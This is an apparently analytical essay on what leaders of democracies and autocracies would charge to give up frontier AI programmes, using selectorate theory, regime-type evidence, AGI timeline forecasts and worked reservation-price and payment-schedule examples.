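The evidence on property rights also suggests that democracies can be more patient than their leaders' tenures imply. Clague, Keefer and colleagues (1997), in *Democracy, Autocracy and the Institutions Supportive of Economic Growth*, found that long-lasting democracies protect property better than long-lasting autocracies do, but that countries did not improve when they switched from autocracy to democracy. Knutsen (2011), in *Democracy, Dictatorship and Protection of Property Rights*, disagrees about the switch. He used data on more than 120 countries from 1984 to 2004 and found that democracy does improve protection,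 even after accounting for lasting differences between countries and the possibility that secure property encourages democracy. Either way, established democracies protect property well while replacing their leaders every few years, which would be hard to do if each leader's risk of losing office set the state's discount rate.

Autocracies have more trouble than democracies when a leader leaves office. *Making it Personal* (Way and Weeks 2012) cites research by Milan Svolik showing that most dictators lose power to regime insiders or their own security forces. Outsiders can't anticipate these removals as they can an election. Before signing an AI agreement with a democracy, a foreign government can ask the opposition leader whether she would keep it. In many autocracies, nobody can safely say who the next leader might be, and anyone who gave an opinion on the agreement would be taking a serious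 risk.

### Who has to benefit

Selectorate theory gives a reason to think that the AGI payoff differs between leaders, although the comparison so far has treated it as the same for all of them. In *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002) assume that leaders want to stay in office, and argue that what they must provide to do so depends mainly on the size of the winning coalition, W. A leader can reward coalition members with private goods, such as bribes, contracts and monopolies, or with public goods that benefit everyone, such as the rule of law or national security.

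In their example, a leader has $1,000, and spending it all on a public good would benefit everyone in the country by $20. If she needs ten supporters, she can give them $100 each instead, and they will prefer the money. If she needs a hundred, she can give them only $10 each, and they will prefer the public good. Their preference switches at fifty supporters, when each would get $20. Leaders of democracies need many supporters, so they provide public goods because private ones would cost too much. This explanation doesn't require them to differ in character from autocrats.

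The other part of the theory concerns loyalty. The selectorate, S, is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader, such as voters in a democracy or, in some one-party states, party members. A supporter who helps a challenger take power may not be kept on, and in the model his chance of a lasting place is W/S. That chance is 1% if a leader depends on ten people out of a selectorate of 1,000, and 50% if winning takes half the electorate. Supporters in the small coalition have much more to lose by defecting, so their leader can spend less to keep them loyal and take the difference for herself.

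Valenzuela Correa and Smith (2025), in *Political Life Cycles and Dispute Onset*, add that this advantage grows over time in autocracies but hardly at all in democracies, because it comes from supporters' growing confidence that the leader will keep rewarding them privately. Saddam Hussein had been in power for about ten years when he invaded Kuwait, and he survived a crushing defeat, whereas Anthony Eden, who had been British prime minister for 18 months at the time of the Suez Crisis, resigned. Their explanation fits their data on military disputes in 178 countries from 1840 to 2014. New leaders of both kinds were about equally unlikely to get into disputes, but autocrats became more likely to do so the longer they stayed, while democratic leaders became slightly less likely. If this holds for concessions as well as wars, an established autocrat could sign an unpopular AI agreement at less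 risk to his position than a democratic leader or a new autocrat.

The $1,000 example can be extended to AI restraint, although the theory's creators did not do this. Suppose that closing the frontier programme would cost every citizen a benefit worth $30 today, through slower growth and later medical advances. The leader has to make up that loss to each of her W supporters. She can pay them privately, or she can buy a public good worth $30 to everyone, which costs $1,500 at the prices in the example. The smallest payment she could accept is

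$30 × W or $1,500, whichever is less

A leader with ten supporters would accept $300, while one with fifty or more would want $1,500. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues give every player in their model the same discount factor, so this difference doesn't come from patience. If autocracies accepted less money for AI restraint, that wouldn't show that they discounted AGI more heavily.

The result depends on AGI's benefits being public. If the programme would earn $2,000 that the leader controls, such as profits from a state-owned AI company, she would want $2,000 to give it up, whatever the size of her coalition, because the payment would replace the lost money. An autocrat who expects AI to help him stay in power might want far more.

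Restraint may also prevent a catastrophe, and that extra safety is a public good too. If every citizen valued it at $10, the required payment would fall by $100 for the leader with ten supporters and by $500 for the leader with a hundred. So a democracy would be more expensive to compensate, but easier to persuade by arguing that the technology is dangerous.

The form of payment matters for the same reason. AI services for hospitals and universities reach everyone, which suits a leader who needs millions of votes. An autocrat with ten key supporters would get as much political benefit from $300 in cash as from public services that cost $1,500.

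The nearest real transactions are foreign aid deals in which a rich country pays a poorer one to change a policy. *A Political Economy of Aid* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith 2009) examined aid from the mostly rich members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) between 1960 and 2001. Poor countries with small coalitions were the most likely to receive aid. Among recipients, the amount rose with the size of the coalition, the country's wealth and the policy's importance to the donor. *Foreign Aid and Policy Concessions* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith 2007), an earlier study of American aid, found a similar pattern. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's model, these deals benefit the leaders on both sides and harm the recipient's citizens, who lose the policy and receive little of the money.

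This is reasonable evidence that small-coalition governments sell concessions for less, but it only partly applies to frontier AI. The states closest to the frontier are rich or powerful, and few issues could matter more to a buyer. In the study, both of these raise the price, and for frontier AI they may matter more than the size of the coalition.

Political scientists also dispute how well the theory predicts public goods. After Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone criticised the statistical methods behind it, Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2008) conceded a point about their handling of control variables, but reported that new tests without the faulty method still supported the theory. *Winning Coalition Size, State Capacity, and Time Horizons* (2015) tested the theory on air pollution, which takes years to fix, and found little evidence that coalition size mattered on its own. Democracies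 controlled pollution better than autocracies when they had capable administrations and the regime was likely to last. AGI's benefits and dangers will probably take at least as long to arrive as clean air, so a large coalition in an unstable country may not make its leader care much about either.

### Kings, parties and strongmen

Kings, military juntas, ruling parties and strongmen can all rely on a small winning coalition, but they have different reasons to think about the future. In *Property rights in dictatorships*, Knutsen and Fjelde (2013) compared monarchies with military, one-party and multiparty autocracies. They found that monarchies protected property better than the other dictatorships and did relatively well even compared with democracies.

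Knutsen and Fjelde attribute this to succession. As in Olson's account, a king plans for his dynasty, and the people around him can be fairly sure that they or their relatives will remain in the elite after he is gone. In other dictatorships, insiders often don't know whether they'll survive the ruler's fall, so they have more reason to take what they can while he is in power. But there are few ruling monarchies, and several depend on oil revenue, so the comparison may partly reflect something other than succession.

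At the other extreme are personalist dictatorships, in which one man dominates the army, the party and the government. Way and Weeks studied which regimes pursued nuclear weapons between 1946 and 2009. Earlier studies had found almost no difference between democracies and autocracies. Way and Weeks suspected that these studies had mixed two kinds of autocrat, so they scored each regime on eight questions, such as whether access to high office depended on the ruler's favour and whether he personally controlled the security forces. Stalin and Mao counted as personalist, while Khrushchev and Jiang Zemin, who led the same parties, did not.

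Way and Weeks used two lists of nuclear weapons programmes. Personalist regimes were pursuing weapons in 5.4% of the years studied according to one list and 7% according to the other, compared with 2.7% and 2.1% for all other regimes. After allowing for land borders, military resources and income, and leaving out the smallest economies, Way and Weeks estimated that the odds of a personalist regime pursuing weapons were five to six times those of other regimes.

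These rulers might be slow, and so spend more years pursuing a programme without finishing it. To check, Way and Weeks looked only at decisions to start a programme. In one version of the analysis, personalist regimes were two and a half times as likely as other regimes to start one in any given year. This figure is rough because the lists contain only 15 and 17 starts, but it suggests that slowness isn't the whole explanation.

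They give two main reasons for the pattern. First, nuclear weapons can deter foreign powers from overthrowing the regime without the ruler needing a strong conventional army, whose officers are more likely than scientists to stage a coup. Second, a personalist ruler has few people around him who can object to the cost or to the sanctions that follow.

The simple discounting formula has trouble explaining Libya's nuclear programme. On one of the lists, Libya pursued nuclear weapons from 1970 to 2003 without getting them. A ruler with the average autocrat's 16% annual risk of losing power, and ordinary impatience of 3% a year, would value a payoff of 100 in thirty years at about 0.3 today. Muammar Gaddafi may have expected the bomb much sooner, or valued the programme for the prestige and uncertainty it created along the way. He may also have wanted it because he felt insecure. A greater risk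 of falling makes a ruler want a project more if its purpose is to keep him alive and in power.

His fate is unlikely to encourage other rulers to give up such projects. The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, noted that two dictators who had ended their nuclear programmes later lost their regimes and their lives, and that authoritarian leaders may now have a personal interest in keeping such programmes. If personalist rulers come to see frontier AI the same way, they could be the hardest autocrats to buy out, even though their small coalitions should mean they need the smallest payments.

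### When a treaty keeps the ruler in power

Some international agreements help autocrats stay in office. *Cooperative Autocracies*, by Arias, Hollyer and Rosendorff, studies bilateral investment treaties, in which two governments promise not to seize or unfairly tax investments from the other country and let investors take complaints to an international tribunal. Autocracies sign these treaties more readily than democracies. Belarus's Alexander Lukashenko signed 50, while Israel's Yitzhak Rabin signed ten.

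They argue that investors already expect a democracy to respect their property, so a treaty adds little. Investors expect much worse of an autocracy, and a treaty that an outside tribunal can enforce changes their minds. The investment that follows helps the economy, and the ruler can steer some of it towards the people he depends on. In Indonesia, for example, foreign companies felt they had to go into business with relatives of the dictator Suharto.

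Arias and colleagues studied 1,179 leaders of developing countries between 1960 and 2013. They estimate that signing a first treaty cuts the hazard of losing office by 87% in the most autocratic states, with no clear effect in fairly democratic ones. But their published coefficients imply that a first treaty cuts the hazard in the most autocratic states by only 30% to 45%, depending on the model, and that a cut of 87% would take ten or more treaties.

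The smaller figure is also easier to believe. For an autocrat with a hazard of 16%, an 87% cut would lengthen his survival horizon from six years to almost fifty. Even a 40% cut may overstate the effect, because a ruler who already looks secure probably finds it easier to attract treaty partners. Arias and colleagues tried to rule this out with several statistical methods, and their result held up. They also found that the prices of autocracies' government bonds rose in the days after a signing, while those of democracies' bonds did not, which supports their account of how the treaties work.

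An AI package could have the same effect if it brought in foreign data centres, contracts and loans. Suppose it cut the autocrat's hazard by 40%, from 16% to just under 10%. His horizon would lengthen to about ten years, his effective discount rate would fall from 19% to 13%, and a payoff of 100 in ten years would be worth 28 to him instead of 15. The deal would therefore nearly double the value he puts on the AGI payoff he gave up. He would have more reason to ask for better terms, but he wouldn't necessarily break the agreement, because he would also care more about later payments and about avoiding a catastrophe.

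The boost would probably be largest for rulers who had just taken power. The National Interest's *The Political Roots of Poverty* reports that foreign aid helps autocrats most early in their tenure, before they have a firm hold on office. New autocrats may therefore be the keenest to sign, and signing may change them the most.

The comparison with investment treaties is limited. A treaty takes away only a ruler's freedom to seize foreigners' assets, and it brings him more investment than he would otherwise have had. AI restraint would take away a technology that might itself have protected him. A package that strengthens a ruler also has a drawback that his reservation price doesn't include. Arias and colleagues point out that agreements that make autocracy less costly may give leaders less reason to democratize.

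### Do voters discount the future or doubt the promise?

Canadian local politicians who thought that voters were short-sighted were less willing to back a long-term project. It is less clear whether they are right about voters. In *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier*, Jacobs and Matthews (2013) describe an experiment in which Americans considered a plan to raise taxes and trim benefits now to rescue Social Security, the public pension system. The researchers told some participants that without reform the system would run short of money in five years, and told others forty years. Support was nearly 20% higher in the five-year group.

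Jacobs and Matthews found that people valued delayed benefits less mainly because they doubted the benefits would ever arrive. There was little sign of ordinary discounting, such as caring less about the distant future or expecting to be dead by then. When the researchers told people that the reform was a simple matter of bookkeeping and easy to carry out, the effect of the delay shrank. People who trusted the government hardly cared about the delay at all.

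Doubt of this kind can produce the same discounting as impatience. If voters think there is a 5% chance each year that some government will break the promise, they give a benefit due in five years a 78% chance of arriving and a benefit due in forty years a 14% chance. This hazard enters the formula the same way as a leader's hazard of losing office, but it applies to the policy. A government can't do much about impatience, but it can make a promise more believable. In follow-up studies, Jacobs and Matthews found that Americans were more willing to pay higher taxes for education and the environment when the money went into a dedicated trust fund. Their *Policy Attitudes in Institutional Context* (2017) develops this point, linking support for public investment to whether the surrounding institutions make delivery likely.

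Another experiment, *Immediate rewards or delayed gratification?*, asked people about policies whose rewards would take several electoral cycles to arrive and found only a slight preference for immediate rewards. Voters may therefore be more patient than politicians fear, at least when they answer surveys.

None of these experiments covered AI, and distrust could either raise or lower support for AI restraint. Voters who doubt that AGI's benefits will reach them should be willing to give it up for less compensation. But they may also doubt that the other country will keep paying, or that a pause will make anyone safer.

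### Democracies that impose costs early

Some democracies accept early losses for later benefits much more readily than others. In *Institutions, climate change, and the foundations of long-term policymaking*, Finnegan compared climate policy across rich democracies and found that two institutions were associated with stronger action. One is proportional representation, which gives parties seats in line with their share of the vote. A party that loses a few votes then loses only a few seats, so politicians can risk annoying voters. The other is regular bargaining between the state and industry, which lets a government agree on compensation for the companies that a policy would hurt.

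Northern European countries tend to have both, and they have the highest levels of climate investment and few policy reversals. English-speaking countries tend to have neither. Their governments fear voters, so they try to put the cost on industry. Industry then campaigns against the policy, which is often reversed after the next election.

The oil crises of the 1970s offer a better test of how political institutions affect climate policy than a simple comparison of countries, because they hit every country at once. In a simple comparison, countries with strong climate policies might just have greener voters. According to a study that Campos and colleagues review, countries with proportional representation and strong welfare states kept their fuel taxes high after the crises, while fuel taxes in countries with winner-takes-most elections fell by 20% to 40% in real terms over the following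 decade. Proportional representation and strong welfare states protected fuel taxes only where trade unions supported climate policy or stayed neutral.

Bargaining with the losers can also be expensive. In Germany, unions negotiated 40 billion euros and a deadline as late as 2038 for ending coal power. A government that offered to compensate its AI industry for restraint could expect similar demands. The companies would know that the agreement couldn't go ahead without them and would have good reason to exaggerate their losses.

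### What regime type can tell a negotiator

Knowing whether a state is a democracy or an autocracy helps a negotiator work out who has to gain from an AI agreement and in what form. In a democracy, the agreement has to benefit a large part of the public, and opponents can fight it in courts and elections. In an autocracy, it has to satisfy fewer people, who will mostly want money, contracts or protection. These differences would exist even if every government discounted the future at the same rate.

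Regime type is a much weaker guide to the discount rate itself. Way and Weeks found a large difference over nuclear weapons only when they separated personalist rulers from the rest, because comparing democracies with autocracies had hidden it. An elected leader in a country with strong courts and proportional representation may be able to make a longer commitment than a dictator who expects to rule for twenty years, and a king may be able to make a longer one than either.

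Other differences could easily matter more than regime type. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that states' incentives may depend heavily on the gap in AI capabilities between the leading state and its closest rival, and on how strongly each believes in the technology's risks and benefits. A state that is behind may favour a pause because it would stop the leading state from pulling further away. That would look like patience or concern for safety, but the same regime could oppose a pause once it took the lead.

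An agreement on frontier AI would also depend mainly on the United States and China, and averages across more than a hundred countries are a weak guide to either. The United States is an old democracy with powerful courts, but it has winner-takes-most elections and, if Yan is right, a reputation for reversing course every four years. China's horizon depends on whether the Communist Party, as an institution with its own long-term interests, would keep to an agreement after Xi, or whether the commitment would be his alone. Classifying China as an autocracy doesn't settle that, because Way and Weeks put Mao and Jiang in different categories even though the same party governed under both.

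## What would a leader with a short horizon charge for giving up frontier AI?

Suppose a country's frontier AI programme brings in 10 units of benefit a year until AGI arrives, and 1,000 units when it does. Under AI restraint, the country would give up both. The units could be billions of dollars or anything else the decision-maker values. The numbers are meant to illustrate how the price responds to a leader's circumstances, and are not estimates of what a real government would charge.

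Three decision-makers consider the same programme. The state, which never leaves office, discounts at 3% a year. A secure leader has the same ordinary impatience plus a 5% hazard of losing office, so her effective discount rate is 8%. An insecure leader has a hazard of 25% and discounts at 28%. Neither leader cares what happens after leaving office (θ = 0), and the buyer pays in full on signing. If r is the effective discount rate and AGI is T years away, the reservation price is

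10 × [1 − exp(−rT)]/r + 1,000 × exp(−rT)

The part before the plus sign is today's value of the yearly income, and the part after it is today's value of AGI.

| Decision-maker | Effective discount rate | Price with AGI ten years away | Price with AGI three years away | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 3% | 827 | 943 | 14% |
| Secure leader | 8% | 518 | 813 | 57% |
| Insecure leader | 28% | 94 | 452 | 379% |

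If AGI is ten years away, the insecure leader would close the programme for about a ninth of what it is worth to his country. Only 61 of the 94 he would charge is for AGI, and the other 33 is for the income he expects to collect before he loses office.

The leader's price is nearly five times higher when AGI is three years away than when it is ten years away, while the state's is 14% higher. Each year that AGI comes closer adds 32% to its value for the leader but only 3% to its value for the state. A buyer who waited until AGI was three years away, instead of making a deal at ten, would have to pay the leader 358 more or the state 115 more.

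### How far away AGI looked in 2026

Forecasts published in 2026 differ by more than the seven years in this example. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting events). The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

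The AI Futures Project expects AGI much sooner. In November, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, provided nobody deliberately slows development. That standard is harder to meet than the survey's, which is AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on most non-physical work.

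The group's dates have moved quickly. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, it was November 2027, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). He moved the date to November 2027 after METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because AI was helping with the research.

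Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's evidence about the automation of AI research doesn't settle whether AI that is superhuman at that research would soon outperform experts at everything else, which is the main dispute between people with short and long timelines. He also suspects that extra computing power for experiments explains much of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but thinks any plan that assumes more time than that is bad.

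The panel's median of 2050 has a different weakness. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. This is a good reason to expect AGI before 2050, but much weaker evidence for 2027.

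In December 2026, an arrival at the end of 2027 is one year away and an arrival in 2050 is about 23 years away. The prices in the example become:

| Decision-maker | AGI in one year | AGI in 23 years |
|---|---|---|
| State | 980 | 668 |
| Secure leader | 933 | 264 |
| Insecure leader | 764 | 37 |

With AGI a year away, the insecure leader's price is only 22% below the state's, so his tenure hardly matters. With AGI 23 years away, his price is about a twentieth of the state's. (AGI's benefits could take several years to spread after it arrives, which would make tenure matter more even on the shortest timelines.)

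Leaders are presumably unsure when AGI will arrive too, and this uncertainty greatly raises the insecure leader's price. If he sees a one-in-five chance of AGI in one year and otherwise expects it in 23, his price is 183, almost five times what it would be if he were certain of the later date. The state's price rises by only 9%, from 668 to 730. A buyer who relies on the experts' median could badly underestimate what the leader will ask for, even if the leader also thinks that AGI will probably take decades.

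### A leader who wants to be remembered

With an after-office weight of 0.3, the insecure leader values the ten-year AGI payoff at about 265 instead of 61. If he gives the same weight to the yearly income, his full price is

0.3 × 827 + 0.7 × 94 = 314

In general, the price is θ times what the state would ask plus 1 − θ times what an indifferent leader would ask. A leader who cares somewhat about his legacy therefore also reacts less to news about timelines. His price at three years is 599, less than twice his price at ten years.

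Legacy affects a leader's price more the further away AGI is. If AGI is 23 years away, a legacy parameter θ of 0.3 raises the insecure leader's price from 37 to 226. If it is one year away, the same θ raises the price by only 8%, so a negotiator who expects AGI that soon can nearly ignore legacy.

### When AGI would do more harm than good

So far the example includes only AGI's benefits. Suppose AGI also brings a 13% chance of a disaster that would cause a loss of 10,000, which is an expected loss of 1,300, and that AI restraint would prevent the disaster. AGI would then leave the country 300 worse off on average.

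With AGI ten years away, the state values the programme's income at 86 and the net loss from AGI at 222. Its reservation price is therefore −136, meaning it would accept restraint without payment and even pay up to 136 for it. The secure leader, whose reservation price is −66, would also accept restraint without payment. But the insecure leader would still ask for about 15. He values the income at 34 and the net loss at only 18, because he expects to enjoy most of the income himself and leave the danger to a successor.

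A short horizon can therefore make restraint cheap to buy, but it can also block restraint that is in the country's interest. Here, any foreign government that feared the programme could pay the insecure leader 15 to give it up. If nobody offered the money, he would continue a programme that his country would be better off without.

The reversal comes at a hazard of about 16%. That is also the average for autocrats between 1969 and 1990, but the match is a coincidence, because different payoffs would put the reversal at a different hazard. A leader with the average democratic hazard of 28% would ask for about 17.

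*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models the same choice for states. Two rival states each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the harm from losing control of the technology would be large enough compared with the benefit of winning safely, each state does best by pausing. How large the harm must be also depends on the size of the gap between the rivals, how much the winner gains over the loser, and how sure they are that superintelligence is possible.

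The players in their model are states, but a leader may need to face a larger potential catastrophe than a state would before wanting to stop. In the ten-year example, the state would stop without payment once the expected loss from AGI passed 1,117, while the insecure leader would stop only once it passed 1,552. At a 15% risk, the loss from a catastrophe would therefore have to exceed 7.4 times the value of AGI for the state and 10.3 times for the leader.

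Shorter timelines have the opposite effect on a leader who thinks AGI would be harmful on balance. With an expected loss of 1,300, the insecure leader wants payment only if AGI is more than eight years away. If it is three years away, he would himself pay up to 109 for restraint. So convincing him that AGI is close raises his price only if he expects it to go well. If the November forecasts are right, his beliefs about the danger will matter far more than his expected time in office.

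Every leader also probably gives some weight to a catastrophe that would happen after he leaves office, since a disaster that killed everyone would kill him too. If the insecure leader ignored all of AGI's benefits after his departure but gave the disaster just 2% of its full weight, he would accept restraint without compensation. The reversal is more plausible for dangers that a retired leader could mostly escape, such as mass unemployment or the gradual weakening of the country's institutions.

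A government could also give up frontier AI later, though the example assumes it must choose now or never. If it expects a net loss in ten years, it could collect the income for nine and then stop. Waiting is dangerous mainly if stopping gets harder over time, or if AGI arrives earlier than the government expected.

### When a rival might build AGI anyway

A more serious problem is that restraint prevents the disaster only if other countries also hold back. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race in which the winner takes nearly everything and a failure ruins both sides. Waiting doesn't protect a country from its rival's mistake, so the harm from a catastrophe counts equally whether it waits or deploys, and doesn't affect its choice. Each side then deploys AGI even when the expected result is bad for it, and the prospect of a worse catastrophe doesn't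 deter either of them. Tan stresses that this holds however patient the players are.

In the example, if a rival were certain to build AGI and cause the same expected loss, restraint would prevent none of that loss. The state's price would rise back from −136 to 827, and the insecure leader's from 15 to 94. A guarantee that rivals would also stop is therefore worth 963 to the state but only 79 to the leader. He would have little reason to put money or political effort into verification, even if it were the most valuable part of the agreement for his country.

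Tan reaches the opposite conclusion from Roussel's group about whether a large enough catastrophe stops a race. His result conflicts with an earlier model in a similar way, and he attributes that conflict to timing. The earlier model covers the choice to cooperate before a race begins, whereas his covers the choice to deploy once the rival is already accelerating.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that a country can influence whether its rivals race, through cooperation and deterrence, and that racing makes rivals more likely to race too. They also doubt that the first country to build AGI could dominate the rest, which would make coming second less frightening. If they are right, a leader who holds back gets more safety in return than Tan's model suggests. But their argument concerns national self-interest, and a leader with a four-year horizon may be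 unmoved by it even if it is correct.

### If AI helps a ruler stay in power

All these prices depend on the assumption that a leader's hazard of losing office is fixed. A ruler who expects AI to protect him would value the bargain very differently, because giving up AI would make him more likely to lose office.

The best evidence that AI can do this comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined about a decade of data on AI companies, government contracts and social unrest. It found that local unrest led the authorities to buy more facial recognition technology, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. It also found that suppressing unrest benefited AI innovation, so a ruler may get both less unrest and a stronger AI industry.

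But AI restraint would leave facial recognition cameras in place, because facial recognition isn't frontier AI. The study shows that rulers can gain security from AI, but it doesn't show that they would lose much by giving up the most advanced systems. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) also covers uses that may not need frontier AI. It argues that AI sharply reduces the money and labour needed for mass surveillance, and that the data can be used for predictive policing, which lets a government act against people before they have done anything. Governments outside the established autocracies buy such tools too.

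*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) gives a reason to think that more capable systems would further strengthen a ruler's hold on power. Every government relies on police, soldiers and intelligence officers, who can refuse orders, overthrow it or let others overthrow it. An automated security force would weaken these limits on the government, and it might also predict and stop protests before they put any pressure on it. A ruler with such a force would need fewer people's support, so his winning coalition would shrink. For an autocrat whose greatest danger is his own officers, this could be worth more than economic growth.

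To see how much this could change the price, suppose that holding office is itself worth 10 units a year to a leader. Suppose also that the frontier programme would immediately cut the insecure leader's hazard from 25% to 5%, with AGI still ten years away and no risk of catastrophe. If he keeps the programme, he discounts at 8%, so the programme is worth 518 to him and office is worth 10/0.08, or 125. If he signs, he keeps only an office worth 10/0.28, or 36. His reservation price is

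518 + 125 − 36 = 607

If AI helps a leader with a short horizon stay in office, he would charge more than six times the 94 he would ask for if it had no effect on his survival. The extra years in office account for only 89 of the increase. Most of it comes from his now expecting to be in power when AGI arrives.

A leader could also lose office by falling behind. If signing would raise the secure leader's hazard from 5% to 25%, perhaps because her opponents would accuse her of surrendering to a foreign rival, the same calculation applies and she also asks for 607. Without that fear she would have asked for 518, so it adds 17% to her price. The promise of safety has a much larger effect on the insecure leader's price, multiplying it by more than six.

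### If AI makes a ruler less safe

AI could also shorten a ruler's time in power. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Such states depend on loyalty to the nation, the party or the cause, and an autonomous system can only simulate loyalty. If AI brings the economic gains its developers promise, the regime will also face more unemployed and resentful citizens while struggling to control the systems that replaced them.

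*Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a more immediate danger. Mythos is an Anthropic model that can carry out advanced cyberattacks. The post predicts that competitors' models, and eventually openly available ones, will catch up. Smaller groups with less expertise could then disrupt important digital infrastructure, and a few well-placed conspirators might need much less force to seize power.

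If the frontier programme would raise the secure leader's hazard of losing office from 5% to 25%, keeping it would be worth 130 to her, with 94 coming from the programme and 36 from her office. Signing would leave her with an office worth 125, so her reservation price for giving up the programme would be only about 5.

This calculation assumes that the threat comes from her own country's programme. If conspirators could use foreign models, closing the domestic programme wouldn't protect her and might leave her with weaker defences. She would need an agreement that also limited what other countries built and released.

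AGI has the same payoff and arrival date in all these cases, yet the price ranges from 5 to 607 depending on what the leader thinks AI will do to their survival. Nobody has measured this for frontier AI. Rulers who personally control their security forces would probably see more protection in AI, since they already choose whom to equip with it. Such rulers also pursued nuclear weapons most often.

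### Gambling to stay in office

Some leaders who expect to lose power take large risks to keep it, rather than taking whatever they can get quickly. Political scientists call this gambling for resurrection. The idea goes back to George Downs and David Rocke, who argued in 1994 that a leader whose war is going badly may keep fighting because he will lose office if he stops, while a lucky turn could still save him. A heavier defeat does him little further harm, since he can lose office only once, although it may do his country great harm.

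Valenzuela Correa and Smith include this possibility in their model of military disputes. A leader's supporters judge her on her general performance and, if there is a dispute, on its outcome. Both depend partly on luck and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), so a dispute makes her final standing harder to predict.

Taking more risk helps leaders who are likely to lose office and hurts those who are likely to stay. Suppose a leader's expected performance is one standard deviation below what she needs to survive, which gives her a 16% chance of staying. A risky venture that doubled the standard deviation without changing the average would raise her chance to 31%. For a leader who is one standard deviation above the requirement, the same venture would cut the chance from 84% to 69%.

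Israel's prime minister Menachem Begin took such a risk in June 1981, when he ordered an airstrike on an Iraqi nuclear facility three weeks before an election. The strike succeeded, and his party finished about 10,000 votes ahead of its nearest rival. The broader evidence is less clear. One study that Valenzuela Correa and Smith review found that American presidents were more likely to use force in election years, and another found that the risk of conflict was highest when an election came during a weak economy. Others found that wars more often begin early in an electoral term, when a leader has the least need to gamble.

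Nobody has studied gambling for resurrection with AI. If it works the same way, a leader heading for defeat could want to speed up the frontier programme in the hope of a breakthrough. If staying in office were worth 125, raising his chance of survival from 16% to 31% would add about 19 to his reservation price. For the leader who is likely to survive, the same gamble would lower the price by about 19. The insecure leader would then demand more to give up frontier AI than his discount rate suggests.

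Gambling on AGI would help a leader keep office only if the breakthrough came before he lost it. That makes little sense if AGI is 23 years away and the election is next spring, but much more sense on the AI Futures Project's shorter timeline. A leader could also gamble on something less than AGI, such as a new military system or a well-publicised national project, whose results might impress supporters in time.

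An AI agreement could be a gamble too. A president who is behind in the polls might risk everything on a summit with a rival power, because failure would only make a likely defeat more certain. Such a president might sign for very little money, as long as the ceremony came before the election.

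## Why do leaders with short horizons want to be paid upfront?

The insecure leader in the worked example would close his frontier AI programme for 94 if AGI is ten years away and he is paid when he signs. The buyer might prefer to spread the payments out, or to pay only after years of compliance. The leader would accept either arrangement, but for much larger sums, because he discounts later payments at 28% a year.

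Suppose the buyer pays the same amount every year for ten years. To the leader, one unit a year is worth

[1 − exp(−0.28 × 10)]/0.28 = 3.35

today, so he needs 94/3.35, or about 28 a year. If the buyer pays nothing until year ten, each unit is worth exp(−2.8), or 0.0608, and he needs about 1,550.

The buyer is a patient government that discounts at 3%. At that rate, one unit a year for ten years costs 8.64 today, and one unit in year ten costs 0.74. Multiplying by the sums the leader wants gives the cost of each arrangement:

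| How the buyer pays | Amount | Worth to the leader today | Cost to the buyer today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, on signing | 94 | 94 | 94 |
| Every year for ten years | 28 a year | 94 | 243 |
| Once, in year ten | 1,550 | 94 | 1,150 |

Putting off a payment by a year saves the buyer 3% in interest, but the leader then wants 32% more. If buyer and leader share the same ordinary impatience, a single payment after t years costs the buyer

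94 × exp(ht)

where h is the leader's hazard of losing office. So the whole extra cost of waiting comes from the leader's doubt that he will be there to collect. He has only an 8% chance of still governing in year ten, but the buyer has to pay whoever is in power.

A buyer could bring the expected cost back down to 94 by promising the 1,550 only if this leader was still in office. But any successor would then have no reason to keep the programme closed, and the arrangement would look a lot like a bribe.

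Front-loading, or paying most of the compensation early in the agreement, is good for the buyer and the leader but bad for the leader's country. With the lump sum, the country receives 94 for a programme worth 827 to it. For the country to break even, a single payment would have to come almost nine years after signing.

The preference for early money weakens quickly if the leader cares about what happens after he leaves office. With an after-office weight of 0.3, delaying payment until year ten multiplies the buyer's cost by 2.8, compared with 12 for a leader who doesn't care at all. Present bias would make early money more attractive.

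### Money already delivered is a weak incentive

A leader who has been paid his 94 could restart the programme the next day. If closing it did no lasting damage, the programme would still be worth 94 to him, and he would have the money as well. The lump sum is therefore cheap only if something else stops him from cheating.

Yearly payments work better, but not well enough to keep the leader in the agreement. Suppose the buyer stops paying if the leader breaks the agreement, and a restarted programme would still reach AGI on the original date. After five years, the leader's remaining payments are worth 76 to him. The programme is worth 274 because AGI is now only five years away, so he would restart it.

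To keep him from restarting, the remaining payments must always be worth at least as much to him as the programme. The cheapest such schedule matches the programme's benefits, paying 10 a year and then 1,000 in year ten. It costs the buyer 827, the same as the patient state would have charged. A buyer who relies on payments alone to prevent cheating therefore saves nothing by dealing with an insecure leader.

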